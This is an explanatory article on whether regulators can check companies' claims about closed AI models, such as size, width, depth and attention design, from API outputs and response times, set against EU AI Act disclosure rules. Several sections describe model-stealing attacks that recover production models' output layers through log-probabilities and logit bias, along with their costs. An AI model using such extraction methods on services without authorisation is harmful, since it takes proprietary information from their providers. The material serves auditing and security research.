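# Can regulators verify claims about closed AI models from their outputs and response times?

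## What companies disclose about closed models and what an outsider can observe

A closed AI model is one whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, the company does not release. Customers use it through an API, which lets their software send requests to the model and receive answers. OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini all work this way. *OPEN-1B* (2026), which describes a project to train a fully auditable model, distinguishes closed models from two more transparent tiers: open-weight models, whose weights users can obtain, and open-source models, whose training process is also public.

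The European Union's AI Act requires companies to document how they designed and trained general-purpose models. The AI Office, the body within the European Commission that enforces those rules, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026). A company responds with a disclosure, its own statement about a model whose internals the reader has not seen. The AI Office can also demand access to a model, but researchers have inferred some properties of closed models using only the text, probabilities and response times that a customer receives. If those inferences are accurate enough, a regulator could check a disclosure without the company's cooperation.

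A company may describe its model's architecture (the type of network and how its parts connect) and its parameter count (the number of learned values). Many current models use only some of their parameters on any given piece of text, so they have both a total count and a smaller active count. The company may also state the training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model. This number matters legally because the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs in its most heavily regulated class, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. For the running service, the company may state the number format in which it stores the weights and the hardware that runs the model. It also states, or at least implies, that the model it serves to customers is the one it documented, or the one that outside testers examined.

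### What companies publish

Little of this is public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), in which academic researchers score AI developers each year, found that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the drop may be due to the researchers changing their indicators and making several stricter. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, and the use and impact of their models after release. Six of the thirteen companies (Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI) earned no points for information about the model itself, according to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). A zero doesn't necessarily mean that a company disclosed nothing, because the basic indicator in that category combines size and architecture with simpler facts, such as whether the model accepts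 images.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes the model as a sparse mixture-of-experts transformer and names the type of chip Google used to train it. It doesn't give the total or active parameter count, the number of layers or the training compute. OpenAI discloses less. The section on data and training in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a few paragraphs long and covers the filtering of training data and the use of reinforcement learning to make the model reason before it answers. That section doesn't mention architecture, size or compute.

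The same companies can disclose a good deal about a model when they release its weights. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2026) lists the sizes of Google's open-weight models, which range from 2.3 to 31 billion parameters, and says which architectures the family includes. Google loses little by disclosing the sizes, because anyone with the files can count the parameters. Gemini's weights are not public, so outsiders have to rely on what Google says about it, and Google has not disclosed its size.

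### What EU law requires, and who gets to read it

European authorities are entitled to much more information than the public. The AI Act's *Annex XI* requires a general-purpose model's technical documentation to include "the architecture and number of parameters", the computational resources used for training, the training time and the energy consumption. The company must keep this documentation up to date and provide it on request to the AI Office and national authorities, according to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, which shows the law as amended to July 2026.

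Companies must also give a separate set of documents to downstream providers, the firms that build the model into their own AI systems. The list on the European Commission's *Annex XII* page again includes the architecture and number of parameters, but not training compute. Companies that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and architecture public, are exempt from both duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

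These disclosures do not make the figures public. Article 53 requires a company to publish only a summary of the content it used for training, and that summary can be vague about quantity. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists the amount of text as "more than 10 trillion tokens", the highest of the template's three brackets, which has no upper limit. The AI Act's *Article 78* obliges authorities to protect trade secrets in the information they receive, to request only data that is strictly necessary, and to delete it once they no longer need it. The Code of Practice's *Transparency Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that companies can follow to show compliance, encourages signatories to consider publishing some of their documentation but does not require them to publish it.

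The code also comes with a template, the Code of Practice's *Model Documentation Form*, which shows how precise a disclosure has to be. OpenAI states in its training summary that it has signed the code. The form asks for different levels of detail depending on the reader:

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | general description, about 20 words | same | same |
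| Total parameters | at least two significant figures | a bracket | a bracket |
| Active parameters | no line | no line | no line |
| Training compute | at least two significant figures | order of magnitude | nothing |
| Training time | days, and days per type of chip | a range of months | nothing |
| Compute for a benchmark task after training | at least two significant figures | same | nothing |
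| Number format in service | no line | no line | no line |
| Evidence of the model's authenticity | where available | where available | nothing |

The top bracket for total parameters is "more than 1 trillion". Models with 1.1 trillion and 10 trillion parameters fall in the same bracket, so for the largest models a national authority learns little more than that the model is very large. Downstream providers get the same bracket, even though Annex XII refers to the "number of parameters" without mentioning ranges. The architecture entry is even less specific, because twenty words leave room for "sparse mixture-of-experts transformer" but hardly any for the width, the depth or the number of experts. A separate entry covers the key design specifications in about 100 words, but it also requires only a general description.

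What an outside test can check therefore depends on who runs it. The AI Office can compare an estimate with a fairly exact total. A national authority can only check whether the estimate falls in the declared bracket, and a researcher outside government usually has no declared figure to compare it with.

### How a language model turns text into a next token

Any outside inference about a model's size or design depends on how the model computes an answer. Suppose a customer sends the words "The capital of France is". Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. This text might become five tokens, one for each word. The model replaces each token with a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The length of that vector is the model's width, or hidden dimension, which could be 4 in a toy model and is in the thousands in a large one.

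The five vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and the number of layers is the depth. Nearly all large language models are transformers, and a transformer layer has two main parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. For example, the vector at "is" picks up information from the vectors at "capital" and "France". The second, a feed-forward network, transforms the vector at each position separately. Each layer outputs vectors of the same length as those it receives, and this length is the width of the whole stack.

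After the last layer, the model compares the final vector at "is" with a stored vector for every token in the vocabulary. Each comparison gives one raw score, called a logit. If the vocabulary held only three tokens, the scores might be 5 for "Paris", 3 for "a" and 1 for "located". A function called softmax turns scores into probabilities by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results:

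P("Paris") = e⁵ / (e⁵ + e³ + e¹) = 148.4 / 171.2 ≈ 0.867

The other two tokens get 0.117 and 0.016. The service picks a token, usually by a random draw weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again to get the next one.

Companies that reveal probabilities normally give their logarithms. In the example, these log-probabilities are about −0.14, −2.14 and −4.14, and the gaps between them are exactly the same as the gaps between the raw scores. They don't show the absolute level of the scores, because adding 10 to all three would leave every probability unchanged. Someone who sees the log-probabilities therefore has the output of the model's last calculation except for one number, which is far more information than the word "Paris" alone.

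### Total and active parameters

A dense model uses every parameter in its layers to process each token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single feed-forward network in a layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and uses only a few of them at a time. Google's open-weight Gemma 4 26B A4B, for example, has 30 layers and 25.2 billion parameters, of which 3.8 billion are active, according to its page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a router selects eight of 128 experts for each token, and one further expert processes every token, as Sebastian Raschka explains in *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*. The active share of parameters is 15%, well above the 6.25% of experts that the router selects, because attention and some other parts of the network run for every token.

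This model's size can correctly be given as 3.8 billion active parameters or 25.2 billion total parameters, a difference of more than sixfold. The two counts have different observable effects. The arithmetic for each token depends on the active parameters, but memory has to hold all 25.2 billion, which takes about 50 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and about 13 at 4 bits. Storing the parameters in a shorter format is called quantization. It makes a model cheaper to run without changing its parameter count, and it can alter the answers slightly.

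A model's quality is a poor guide to either number. Raschka notes that the mixture-of-experts model scores 82.6 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, while the dense 31-billion-parameter model in the same family scores 85.2. The dense model uses about eight times as many parameters per token but scores only 2.6 points higher.

The European form has no line for active parameters, but it has one for the computation that a benchmark task takes, and it gives generating 100,000 tokens as an example. A common rule of thumb is that a model needs about two operations per active parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. The Gemma model would therefore need roughly 7.6 × 10¹⁴ operations for that task, compared with 5 × 10¹⁵ for a dense model with the same total number of parameters. An official could use the reported figure to estimate the number of active parameters,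 provided that the company measured honestly and described the task in enough detail.

### Prefill and decode

A service answers in two stages, called prefill and decode. During prefill, the model processes the whole input at once. All five tokens of "The capital of France is" go through the layers together, and the service keeps some intermediate results to avoid recomputing them. During decode, the model produces the output one token at a time, because each new token depends on the one before it. Each step sends one more token through all the layers, and the hardware reads the weights for that step from memory.

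A customer can observe both stages by timing the response. The delay before the first piece of the answer, called the time to first token, depends heavily on prefill, and the pace at which the rest arrives depends on decode. Both measurements also include network delay and depend on how busy the servers are and how many other requests share them, so neither measures the model alone. OpenAI describes its reasoning models as able to produce a long internal chain of thought before responding, so the wait for the first visible word can include the time spent generating many tokens that the customer never sees.

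### What an outsider sees

With black-box access, an outsider can only send inputs and observe outputs and response times. The text of the answer is always visible. Some APIs also return log-probabilities, typically for a handful of the most likely tokens, and some have offered a logit bias setting, which lets the user raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. A company can withdraw either feature. Prices are also public, but they reflect commercial decisions as well as the cost of running the model.

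Outsiders cannot see a closed model's weights, intermediate vectors, training data or server load. A regulator who relies on black-box methods also cannot examine models that the company has not released. For example, OpenAI used Astra internally before the public launch, at first under restricted deployment, and no outsider could have sent it a test question during that period.

Even when a model is on sale, customers cannot see what the company actually runs under that name. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a proposal for cryptographic proofs that an API served the model it advertised, lists ways a company might save money unnoticed. It might switch to a smaller model when demand is high, store the weights in a shorter number format, skip layers, use fewer experts or allow less reasoning. It might also reuse a stored answer to a similar earlier question. According to the paper, none of these can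 be detected from the visible text alone if the company does it on only a small share of requests. A company that swapped the model on every request would leave much more evidence.

Names can mislead even when a company isn't trying to save money. OpenAI (2026) explains in its GPT-5.5 system card that GPT-5.5 Pro is the same model as GPT-5.5, run with a setting that uses more computation per answer. A customer could easily mistake them for models of different sizes. One name can also cover several versions of a model. According to the Astra card, its comparison scores for earlier models may come from later versions of those models than the ones OpenAI tested at launch.

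*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) treats this as a general weakness in claims about hosted AI. A test result can be correct and still be useless to a regulator, because nothing ties the name in the report to the exact configuration that the testers examined. The European form only partly addresses this problem. Signatories promise to update the documentation when a model changes and to keep old versions for ten years after the model goes on the market. But for a model that customers use as a service, the form's example of evidence of authenticity is the web address that receives the requests, which can stay the same while the company replaces everything behind it. For a model that a company distributes as files, the form suggests a secure hash. This is a short code computed from the files that changes if anyone alters them, so it does identify the exact configuration.

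### Estimating a property and verifying a claim

Most of the published work on closed models estimates unknown quantities, giving a figure with a range of error. A regulator who has a company's disclosure needs to verify it, which means deciding whether to accept it, with some known risk of deciding wrongly. Success at either task does not guarantee success at the other.

Suppose a company declares 400 billion total parameters, and an outside method estimates 600 billion, with a 90% prediction interval (the range that should contain the true value nine times out of ten) from 200 billion to 1.8 trillion. That estimate would be useful to a market analyst who knew nothing about the model. It does little to confirm the declaration, because it would be equally compatible with a declaration of 250 billion or 1.5 trillion. It would be strong evidence against a declaration of 20 billion, if the method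 works on models of this type and the company has not interfered with it.

Verifying a company's disclosure is harder than estimating a model's size for a paper. A researcher can often assume that nobody is trying to spoil the measurement, but a regulator is dealing with a company that may gain from passing the check and that controls the model, the servers and the API. *Refereed Learning* (2025), a theoretical paper on checking claims about the performance of black-box models, sets two requirements for such a check. It should take far fewer resources than training a comparable model, and it should not require full trust in whoever makes the claim. Performance is in one respect easier to check than size, because anyone with access can observe some of it, whereas the API's answers don't display a parameter count.

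A company and whoever checks its figures must also define those figures the same way. A model's total and active parameter counts can differ even when both are correct, and a figure for training compute depends on which training runs the company includes. Article 53 lets the Commission set methods for measuring and calculating such figures, in particular training compute and energy, so that the documentation is "comparable and verifiable". Where no such method exists, companies are asked on the form to describe their own.

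Openness makes a model's size easier to verify than its training. Anyone with the published weights can count the parameters, but the weights do not record how much computation produced them. *OPEN-1B* points out that even a published training recipe does not prove how the weights were produced, because training is nondeterministic and the same recipe can produce different weights when run twice. Existing techniques for proving how a model was trained give only probabilistic assurance. To do better, *OPEN-1B* had to build a training run from reproducible operations.

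## Inferring a model's width from token probabilities

Width is the architectural figure that outsiders have measured most exactly. In 2024, researchers found the widths of five closed OpenAI models, and OpenAI confirmed all five. Their method used the last step of the model's calculation, which turns a fairly short vector into a very long list of scores. Because the scores all come from that vector, they can't all vary independently, and the way they vary together shows how many numbers the vector contains, which is the model's width.

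### Why the scores reveal the width

If the width is d, the final vector h contains d numbers, and the vectors the model stores for the tokens form a table W with one row of d numbers for each token. The scores are z = Wh, meaning the model multiplies each number in a token's row by the matching number in h and adds the results. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096 produces 100,000 scores for every prompt, but all of them follow from the 4,096 numbers in h.

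A toy model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of five tokens shows what this implies:

| Token | Stored vector | Score, prompt 1: h = (3, 1) | Score, prompt 2: h = (1, 2) | Score, prompt 3: h = (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| C | (1, 1) | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| D | (2, 1) | 7 | 4 | 15 |
| E | (1, −1) | 2 | −1 | 0 |

For example, the score of D for prompt 1 is 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7. Suppose an outsider can see the three lists of scores but not the stored vectors or h. The first two lists are not multiples of each other, so the width must be at least 2. The third list is the first plus twice the second. The outsider can work this out from tokens A and B alone and then predict the other three scores correctly: 4 + 2 × 3 = 10 for C, 7 + 2 × 4 = 15 for D and 2 − 2 × 1 = 0 for E. Any further prompt would also give a combination of the first two lists,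 so only two lists are independent, however many the outsider collects. The number of independent lists is called the rank, and it cannot exceed the width.

APIs return log-probabilities, which are the raw scores minus a constant that differs for each prompt. For prompt 1 the constant is about 7.07, so token A gets −4.07 and token D gets −0.07. Subtracting a different constant for each prompt can add one dimension, so *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026), a paper about the output layer of language models, puts the rank of the log-probabilities at no more than d + 1. The extra dimension disappears if the outsider uses only the gaps between tokens. Measured from token A, the gaps for B, C, D and E are −2, 1, 4 and −1 for prompt 1, and 1, 2, 3 and −2 for prompt 2. For prompt 3 they are 0, 5, 10 and −5, which is again the first list plus twice the second.

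Computers round numbers, and the rounding errors make every new list look slightly independent of the earlier ones. Researchers therefore calculate singular values, which measure how much the lists vary in each independent direction, and look for the point where these values suddenly become tiny.

The rank can also be smaller than the width if the model doesn't use all its dimensions. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) demonstrates this on a toy network that was 64 wide but whose outputs varied in only 40 dimensions. The method returned 40, with no sign that anything was wrong. A regulator who measures a rank below the declared width therefore hasn't shown that the declaration is false.

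### The exact widths of five OpenAI models

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, first tried the idea on six open-weight models with widths from 768 to 8,192. Their estimates were exact or off by one for five of the six. For GPT-2 Small, which is 768 wide, they estimated 757. They examined the model's internals and found that it uses only 757 dimensions.

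No commercial API showed all the scores, but OpenAI's returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let users set a logit bias. A user could raise the score of an unlikely token until it appeared among the top five, and then correct for the size of the boost, which the user had chosen. Repeating this across the vocabulary recovered the scores up to a constant for each prompt. With OpenAI's permission, the researchers applied the method to five models that were on sale on 1 January 2024:

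| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| Babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| Babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI asked the researchers not to publish the widths of the two GPT-3.5-turbo models. For Ada and Babbage, they also extracted the output layer, the table W, for less than $20 in total. They could recover W only up to a change of coordinates, because a different W with a matching change in h would give exactly the same scores.

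This is unusually good evidence that the method works, because the researchers tested it on real commercial services and the company that knew the correct answers checked the results. The method also depended on the company continuing to offer both logit bias and log-probabilities. The researchers told the affected companies about the problem in December 2023, according to their blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). Google and OpenAI then restricted using the two features together, which made the method much more expensive. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models were not exposed.

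### An estimate for GPT-3.5-turbo

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness and did publish an estimate for GPT-3.5-turbo. They collected nearly 6,000 sets of token probabilities from the model in February 2024, for less than $1,000. The singular values dropped somewhere between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. The researchers treated this as an upper limit on the model's width, because any faulty output in the data looks like an extra dimension. If 504 of the outputs were corrupted, for example, a model with a width of 4,096 would appear to have a width of 4,600. The researchers guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers traditionally choose powers of two.

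That guess is plausible, but it depends more on the convention than on the measurement. Developers also choose other widths. Babbage-002 has a width of 1,536, and two of Meta's early LLaMA models have widths of 5,120 and 6,656. A width of 4,608, which is nine times 512, would fit the measured range without assuming that any outputs were corrupted. Carlini and colleagues had the exact figure for two other versions of GPT-3.5-turbo but withheld it, so readers can't use it to judge the guess.

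### Using the outputs as a signature

Finlayson and colleagues were at least as interested in recognizing models as in measuring them. They propose using a model's set of possible outputs, which they call its image, as a signature. In the toy example, every list of scores lies on the same plane inside a five-dimensional space, and the stored vectors determine which plane. A model with different stored vectors has a different plane, even if its width is the same.

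They tested the idea on Pythia-70m, a small open model whose developers published copies of it from many points during training. An output from the copy saved at step 120,000 fitted the image of that copy but not the image of the one before or after it. A signature can therefore distinguish versions of a model that differ by only a little training. It also gives some information about what changed:

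| What the outsider observes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Same scores, same image | no update |
| Different scores, same image | a new hidden prompt, or training that left the output layer alone |
| Image changed in only a few dimensions | a cheap form of fine-tuning called LoRA |
| Image changed throughout | full fine-tuning |

The third row is still a theoretical possibility, because Finlayson and colleagues left finding an efficient test for it to future work. The signature is better at confirming that two models are the same than at proving they are unrelated. If a company sells someone else's open model under its own name, a matching image would reveal this even if the company had added a hidden prompt. But the company could fine-tune the model slightly first, and the images would no longer match.

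Finlayson and colleagues argue that companies should consider leaving this leak open. Customers could check whether a model had changed without notice, and they would have more reason to trust the company if the model hadn't changed. A competitor would gain little, since knowing the width doesn't help it copy the model. Carlini and colleagues see the same leak mainly as a security problem. They concede that stealing one layer has no immediate practical consequences, but they worry that someone will find a way to extract more. OpenAI and Google acted on that concern.

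The signature could be more useful to a regulator than the width, because the regulator could record it during a test and later compare it with the model on sale. However, this requires probabilities for a large part of the vocabulary. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) describe a much cheaper check that compares the average log-probabilities of a single output token at two times. It could detect changes as small as one step of fine-tuning, and they calculate that running it every hour for a year would cost $0.14 at the GPT-4.1 prices they used. But it shows only that something has changed, which might be the hardware or the hidden prompt rather than the model.

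### Estimating width from one log-probability per token

Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied whether outsiders could still find a model's width after the restrictions. In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, they assumed an API that offers no logit bias and gives only the log-probability of the token the model has just produced. Their method, NightVision, estimates the width from these log-probabilities and then uses response times to estimate depth and parameter count.

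The rank argument still applies, but the data now have gaps, because a token's log-probability is visible only if the model outputs that token. In the toy example, the model would output D about 93% of the time after prompt 1, and B only about once in 430 attempts. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and after any sensible prompt most of them are far less likely than B is here.

Ellis and colleagues therefore used inputs that made the next token very hard to predict, so that the model would spread its choices over many tokens. They sampled up to a million tokens for each of 20,000 such inputs, then discarded inputs and tokens until the remaining table had no gaps. The table had to include more tokens than the model's width, because a table covering 1,000 tokens can't have a rank of 4,000.

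Even then, the width is harder to identify than in the 2024 studies, where the singular values dropped sharply at the width. NightVision's singular values decline gradually, so the researchers have to infer the width from how the curve bends. They chose the settings for this step using seven models and evaluated the method on 32 others. They also rounded each estimate up to a multiple of 128, since developers usually choose such widths.

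The 32 models had open weights and between 135 million and 30 billion parameters. NightVision's width estimates were off by 23% on average. It found the exact width of four models and came within 10% for twelve. Its largest errors, 49 to 64%, were all on dense models from the Llama, Granite and Qwen families.

The overall average understates the error for large models. For models with at least 4 billion parameters, Ellis and colleagues found an average error in width of about 40%, even with a budget of around 800 billion tokens per model. None of the models they tested was wider than 4,096, half the width of the largest model in Carlini and colleagues' tests.

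Width estimates were much more accurate for mixture-of-experts models, with an average error of 9%. Ellis and colleagues suggest that passing each token through only a few experts helps. But the mixture-of-experts models they tested were all 2,048 wide or less, and narrow models are easier to measure whatever their design. The estimates may therefore be less accurate for large commercial models, many of which are mixture-of-experts models.

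If the researchers collect too few samples, the estimate is typically too low. Llama 3.1 8B has a width of 4,096, but with the largest budget the method narrowed its search to between 1,655 and 3,077, which excluded the right answer. If a company had truthfully declared 4,096 for this model, the test would have made the declaration look exaggerated. By contrast, corrupted outputs could only raise the estimate for GPT-3.5-turbo.

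### What the restricted method costs

NightVision typically needed between 10¹¹ and 10¹² tokens per model, most of them input tokens, with a median of about 4 × 10¹¹. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, the median would cost about $400,000 and the range would be $100,000 to $1 million. At $3 per million, the input price Chauvin and colleagues used for GPT-4.1, the median would cost at least $1.2 million. Ellis and colleagues did not count discounts for repeated text, which could lower the cost.

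Time could be as big an obstacle as money. The largest budget in the study corresponds to 20 billion requests of about 40 tokens each, so the median model would take roughly 10 billion requests. Sending them at 1,000 per second would take almost four months. A company would notice this traffic, and it might update the model before the measurement was finished.

Ellis and colleagues calculate that NightVision used 12 to 190 times as many tokens as a version of Carlini and colleagues' method. That version is also limited to one log-probability at a time, but it can use logit bias. The comparison covers only the 23 cases in which NightVision's estimate was within 30% of the true width, while the older method normally gives the width almost exactly. A public authority could afford to use NightVision on a few important models, but it might spend several hundred thousand dollars on an estimate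 that is wrong by half. It would also need a declared width to compare with the estimate, and the short architecture entry on the EU's documentation form leaves little room for one.

### Which APIs still return log-probabilities

All of these methods need an API that returns log-probabilities or offers logit bias. Chauvin and colleagues checked OpenRouter, which gives access to more than 500 models from many companies, and found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach returned log-probabilities, usually for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. These included all the available xAI models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series and many open-weight models.

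OpenAI's documentation suggests more access than its newer models provide. In late November 2026, OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* still listed log-probabilities for up to 20 tokens and a logit bias setting, but warned that support differs between models, particularly for newer reasoning models. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users who tested several models reported that GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 returned the log-probability of the chosen token, but that requests for several alternatives often failed. They also reported that some other GPT-5 models rejected log-probabilities altogether, with an error message saying that reasoning models do not support them. A user in another thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, dated this restriction to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

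Some of the successful requests in the first thread were for models with reasoning switched off. According to OpenAI's model page *GPT-6 Astra*, customers can switch it off for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. If OpenAI still refuses to return log-probabilities during reasoning, regulators will get the least information about the models that interest them most. NightVision is also untested under these conditions, because Ellis and colleagues switched off reasoning in every model that allowed it.

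Anthropic provides even less. Its interface for software written for OpenAI's API ignores requests for log-probabilities and any logit bias, according to its documentation page *OpenAI SDK compatibility*. Ellis and colleagues describe a single log-probability per token as the minimum that modern APIs provide, but outsiders can't get even that for some leading models.

### What the width leaves open

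Even an exact width says surprisingly little about a model's size. Several of the models that Ellis and colleagues list are 2,048 wide, the same as OpenAI's Babbage:

| Model | Layers | Active parameters | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 1.24 billion | 1.24 billion |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 16 | 1.28 billion | 6.92 billion |
| Granite 3.1 2B | 40 | 2.53 billion | 2.53 billion |
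| SmolLM3 3B | 36 | 3.08 billion | 3.08 billion |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 48 | 3.4 billion | 30.5 billion |

The largest of these has about 25 times as many parameters as the smallest. The first two have the same number of layers and almost the same number of active parameters, but OLMoE has more than five times as many total parameters because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Adding experts doesn't change the length of the vectors that a layer passes on, so it doesn't affect the width that an outsider measures.

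Finlayson and colleagues estimated GPT-3.5-turbo's size from its width by assuming that OpenAI had followed common practice. Most known models with a width of 4,096 have around 7 billion parameters, so they thought GPT-3.5-turbo probably had a similar number of active parameters. They acknowledged that the total could be much higher if the model was a mixture of experts. This is a reasonable way to guess a model's size, but a regulator could hardly use it to challenge a company's figure, because the company may have chosen unusual proportions.

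An error in width also leads to a larger error in size. In a dense model of ordinary proportions, each layer's parameter count rises roughly with the square of the width. NightVision's average error is 23%. A width estimate that much too low would make the layers' combined parameter count seem about 41% smaller than it is, even if the number of layers were known exactly.

The same mathematics can't simply be repeated for earlier layers, because it relies on the last step of the calculation being linear. Earlier layers contain nonlinear steps, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way past them. Khilar's work with a toy network suggests that part of the obstacle is that the outputs don't contain enough information. Khilar changed the number of units inside a feed-forward network from 32 to 34 without affecting any output, and in another test found that 1,792 of the 2,048 numbers in one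 internal table could change with no visible effect. It is not known whether this holds to the same degree in full-sized models. Ellis and colleagues used response times to estimate depth, because each additional layer adds to the work of processing a prompt.

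## Inferring depth and attention design from response times

The time a model takes to read a prompt depends on its number of layers and its attention design. Customers can measure that time even when a service reveals no log-probabilities. In 2026 the AI research organisation Epoch AI used these measurements to compare the attention designs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. That study and the depth estimates of Ellis and colleagues both rely on the fact that the computation needed for attention can grow much faster than the prompt's length.

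### Why long prompts are informative

*Mirage* (2026), a paper on protecting AI services against timing leaks, reports that queueing and prefill, the stage in which the model processes the prompt, account for most of the time to first token (TTFT). Prefill on a short prompt is so fast that queueing and network delays can hide differences between model designs. On a prompt of several hundred thousand tokens, prefill takes many seconds, so it makes up a larger share of the wait and is easier to measure. Researchers have used the speed at which later tokens arrive mainly to estimate model size.

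During prefill, the feed-forward network does the same amount of work for every token, so its total work is proportional to the length of the prompt. Full attention, the traditional design, compares each token with itself and every token before it. A prompt of four tokens needs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 comparisons, and a prompt of eight needs 36. A prompt of ℓ tokens needs ℓ(ℓ + 1)/2, so doubling the length of a long prompt roughly quadruples the attention work.

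For a prompt of ℓ tokens and a layer of width d, the feed-forward network and similar steps take work proportional to ℓd², while full attention takes work proportional to ℓ²d. Attention is therefore a small part of the work for short prompts and most of it for very long ones. Ellis and colleagues use a formula to estimate the prompt length at which attention begins to take more work than the other steps. For Llama 3.1 8B, the formula gives about 16,000 tokens.

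Developers have several ways to reduce this growth:

| Attention design | What each token can draw on | How the total work grows |
|---|---|---|
| Full | every earlier token | with the square of the length |
| Sparse | a selection of earlier tokens | partly with the square, but much more slowly |
| Sliding-window | a fixed number of recent tokens | in proportion to the length |
| Linear | a running summary of fixed size | in proportion to the length |

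Many models mix these designs. According to Epoch AI, the open models Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5 have three linear-attention layers for every full-attention layer, which cuts the computation that grows with the square of prompt length to a quarter of what it would be with full attention in every layer. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models use sliding windows. The mix in closed models is usually unknown, but it should affect how steeply the delay rises as prompts get longer.

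### Epoch AI's comparison of GPT and Claude models

OpenAI and Anthropic charge for long prompts in different ways. When a request to a GPT-5.6 model exceeds 272,000 input tokens, OpenAI doubles the input price and charges 1.5 times the usual output price. Anthropic's price per token stays the same at any length. Epoch AI wanted to know whether the delays differ too, so it timed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 on prompts of roughly 50,000 to 900,000 tokens. It then fitted this curve to each model's results:

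TTFT = α + βx + γx²

TTFT is in seconds, and x is the prompt length in millions of tokens. The fixed delay is α, and β covers the work that grows in proportion to prompt length. Full attention should show up in the curvature, γ. If γ is zero, the curve is a straight line.

Epoch AI switched off reasoning and asked for one-word answers, so the response time was almost entirely prefill and the service's overheads. It sent the requests in rounds, each covering every prompt length in shuffled order, so that a busy period would not affect only the long prompts. The fit also allowed each round its own baseline delay, to account for changes in server load.

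Every prompt opened with the same passage of about 2,050 tokens, which the service had already stored, followed by text that it had to process from scratch. The shared opening made the results steadier, and for Sonnet at 250,000 tokens, the typical deviation from the median fell from 0.35 to 0.11 seconds. Epoch AI guesses that the opening sent the requests to the same group of servers, but it did not test this.

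The remaining noise is lopsided, because a queue can make a response slower but never faster than the hardware allows. Epoch AI therefore fitted the curve in three ways. Its main method gives unusually slow requests less influence. Another assumes that every request suffers some extra delay, and a third assumes that only some requests do. All three gave similar curvature for Terra and Sol, and little or none for the Claude models. The table shows the results of the main method, with 95% intervals from a separate calculation that repeatedly resampled whole rounds:

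| Model | Requests | α | β | γ | Interval for γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72 | 0.65 | 5.54 | 8.03 | 6.82 to 9.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30 | 0.59 | 11.57 | 10.42 | 8.97 to 13.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 112 | 0.47 | 13.12 | −0.21 | −1.22 to 1.29 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 48 | 1.80 | 20.36 | 1.58 | −6.30 to 9.70 |

The coefficients show how much longer a customer waits when a prompt grows. At any length x, the delay rises at a rate of β + 2γx seconds per million tokens. For Terra this gives:

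- at 0.1 million tokens: 5.54 + 2 × 8.03 × 0.1 ≈ 7.15 seconds per million, or about 0.07 seconds for another 10,000 tokens
- at 1 million tokens: 5.54 + 2 × 8.03 × 1 ≈ 21.6 seconds per million, or about 0.22 seconds for another 10,000 tokens

The same amount of extra text adds three times as much delay at the longer length, which is slightly longer than Terra's longest test prompts (850,000 tokens). For Sonnet, Epoch AI fitted a straight line, on which another 10,000 tokens add 0.13 seconds at any length.

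Short prompts could not have revealed this difference. At 50,000 tokens, the squared term contributes 0.02 seconds to Terra's fitted delay of 0.95 seconds, well below the noise. At 850,000 tokens, it contributes 5.8 of the 11.2 seconds.

### How far the curves identify the attention design

The evidence for curvature in Terra and Sol is strong. If Sol's delay grew linearly, a curve would fit this much better by chance in only about one in seven billion experiments. Sonnet's result is also informative because its interval is narrow, includes zero and lies far below those of both GPT models. Epoch AI concludes that full attention contributes much less to Claude's processing of long prompts than to GPT's, and that the two companies made very different architectural choices.

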